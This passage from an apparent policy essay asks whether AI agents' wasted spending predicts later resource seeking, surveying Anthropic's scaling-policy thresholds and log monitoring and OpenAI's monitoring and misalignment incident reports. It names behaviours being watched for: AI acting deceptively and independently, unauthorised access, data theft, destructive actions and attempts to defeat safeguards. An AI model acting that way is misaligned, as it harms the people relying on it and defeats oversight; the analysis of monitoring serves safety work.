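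Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, based on how much access a system has to sensitive assets and whether it could act independently and deceptively. The threshold doesn't depend on how much the system consumes. Anthropic also plans to log all its critical AI-development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including worrying behaviour by the AI systems themselves. The logs could reveal runaway consumption, but the policy doesn't list it among the problems to look for.

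A company can act on a warning sign before the event itself, as Anthropic has done. Its policy allows it to declare that AI is dramatically speeding up AI research if it either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared this threshold met in November, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic had years of measured progress to extrapolate from, but nobody has published a comparable record relating the resources agents waste to those they later take.

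OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. In describing its current monitoring, it mentions unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These are more direct evidence of resource seeking than a large bill, but some appear only once the agent has begun to take something.

Voluntary incident reports might eventually supply better evidence. OpenAI has said it is "past time" to define standards for sharing misalignment incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. The company published six reports in September 2026 alongside its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. But such reports cover unexpected or concerning behaviour, so an agent that wasted $500 and did nothing worse might never appear in one. The reports alone therefore can't show how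 often waste is harmless.
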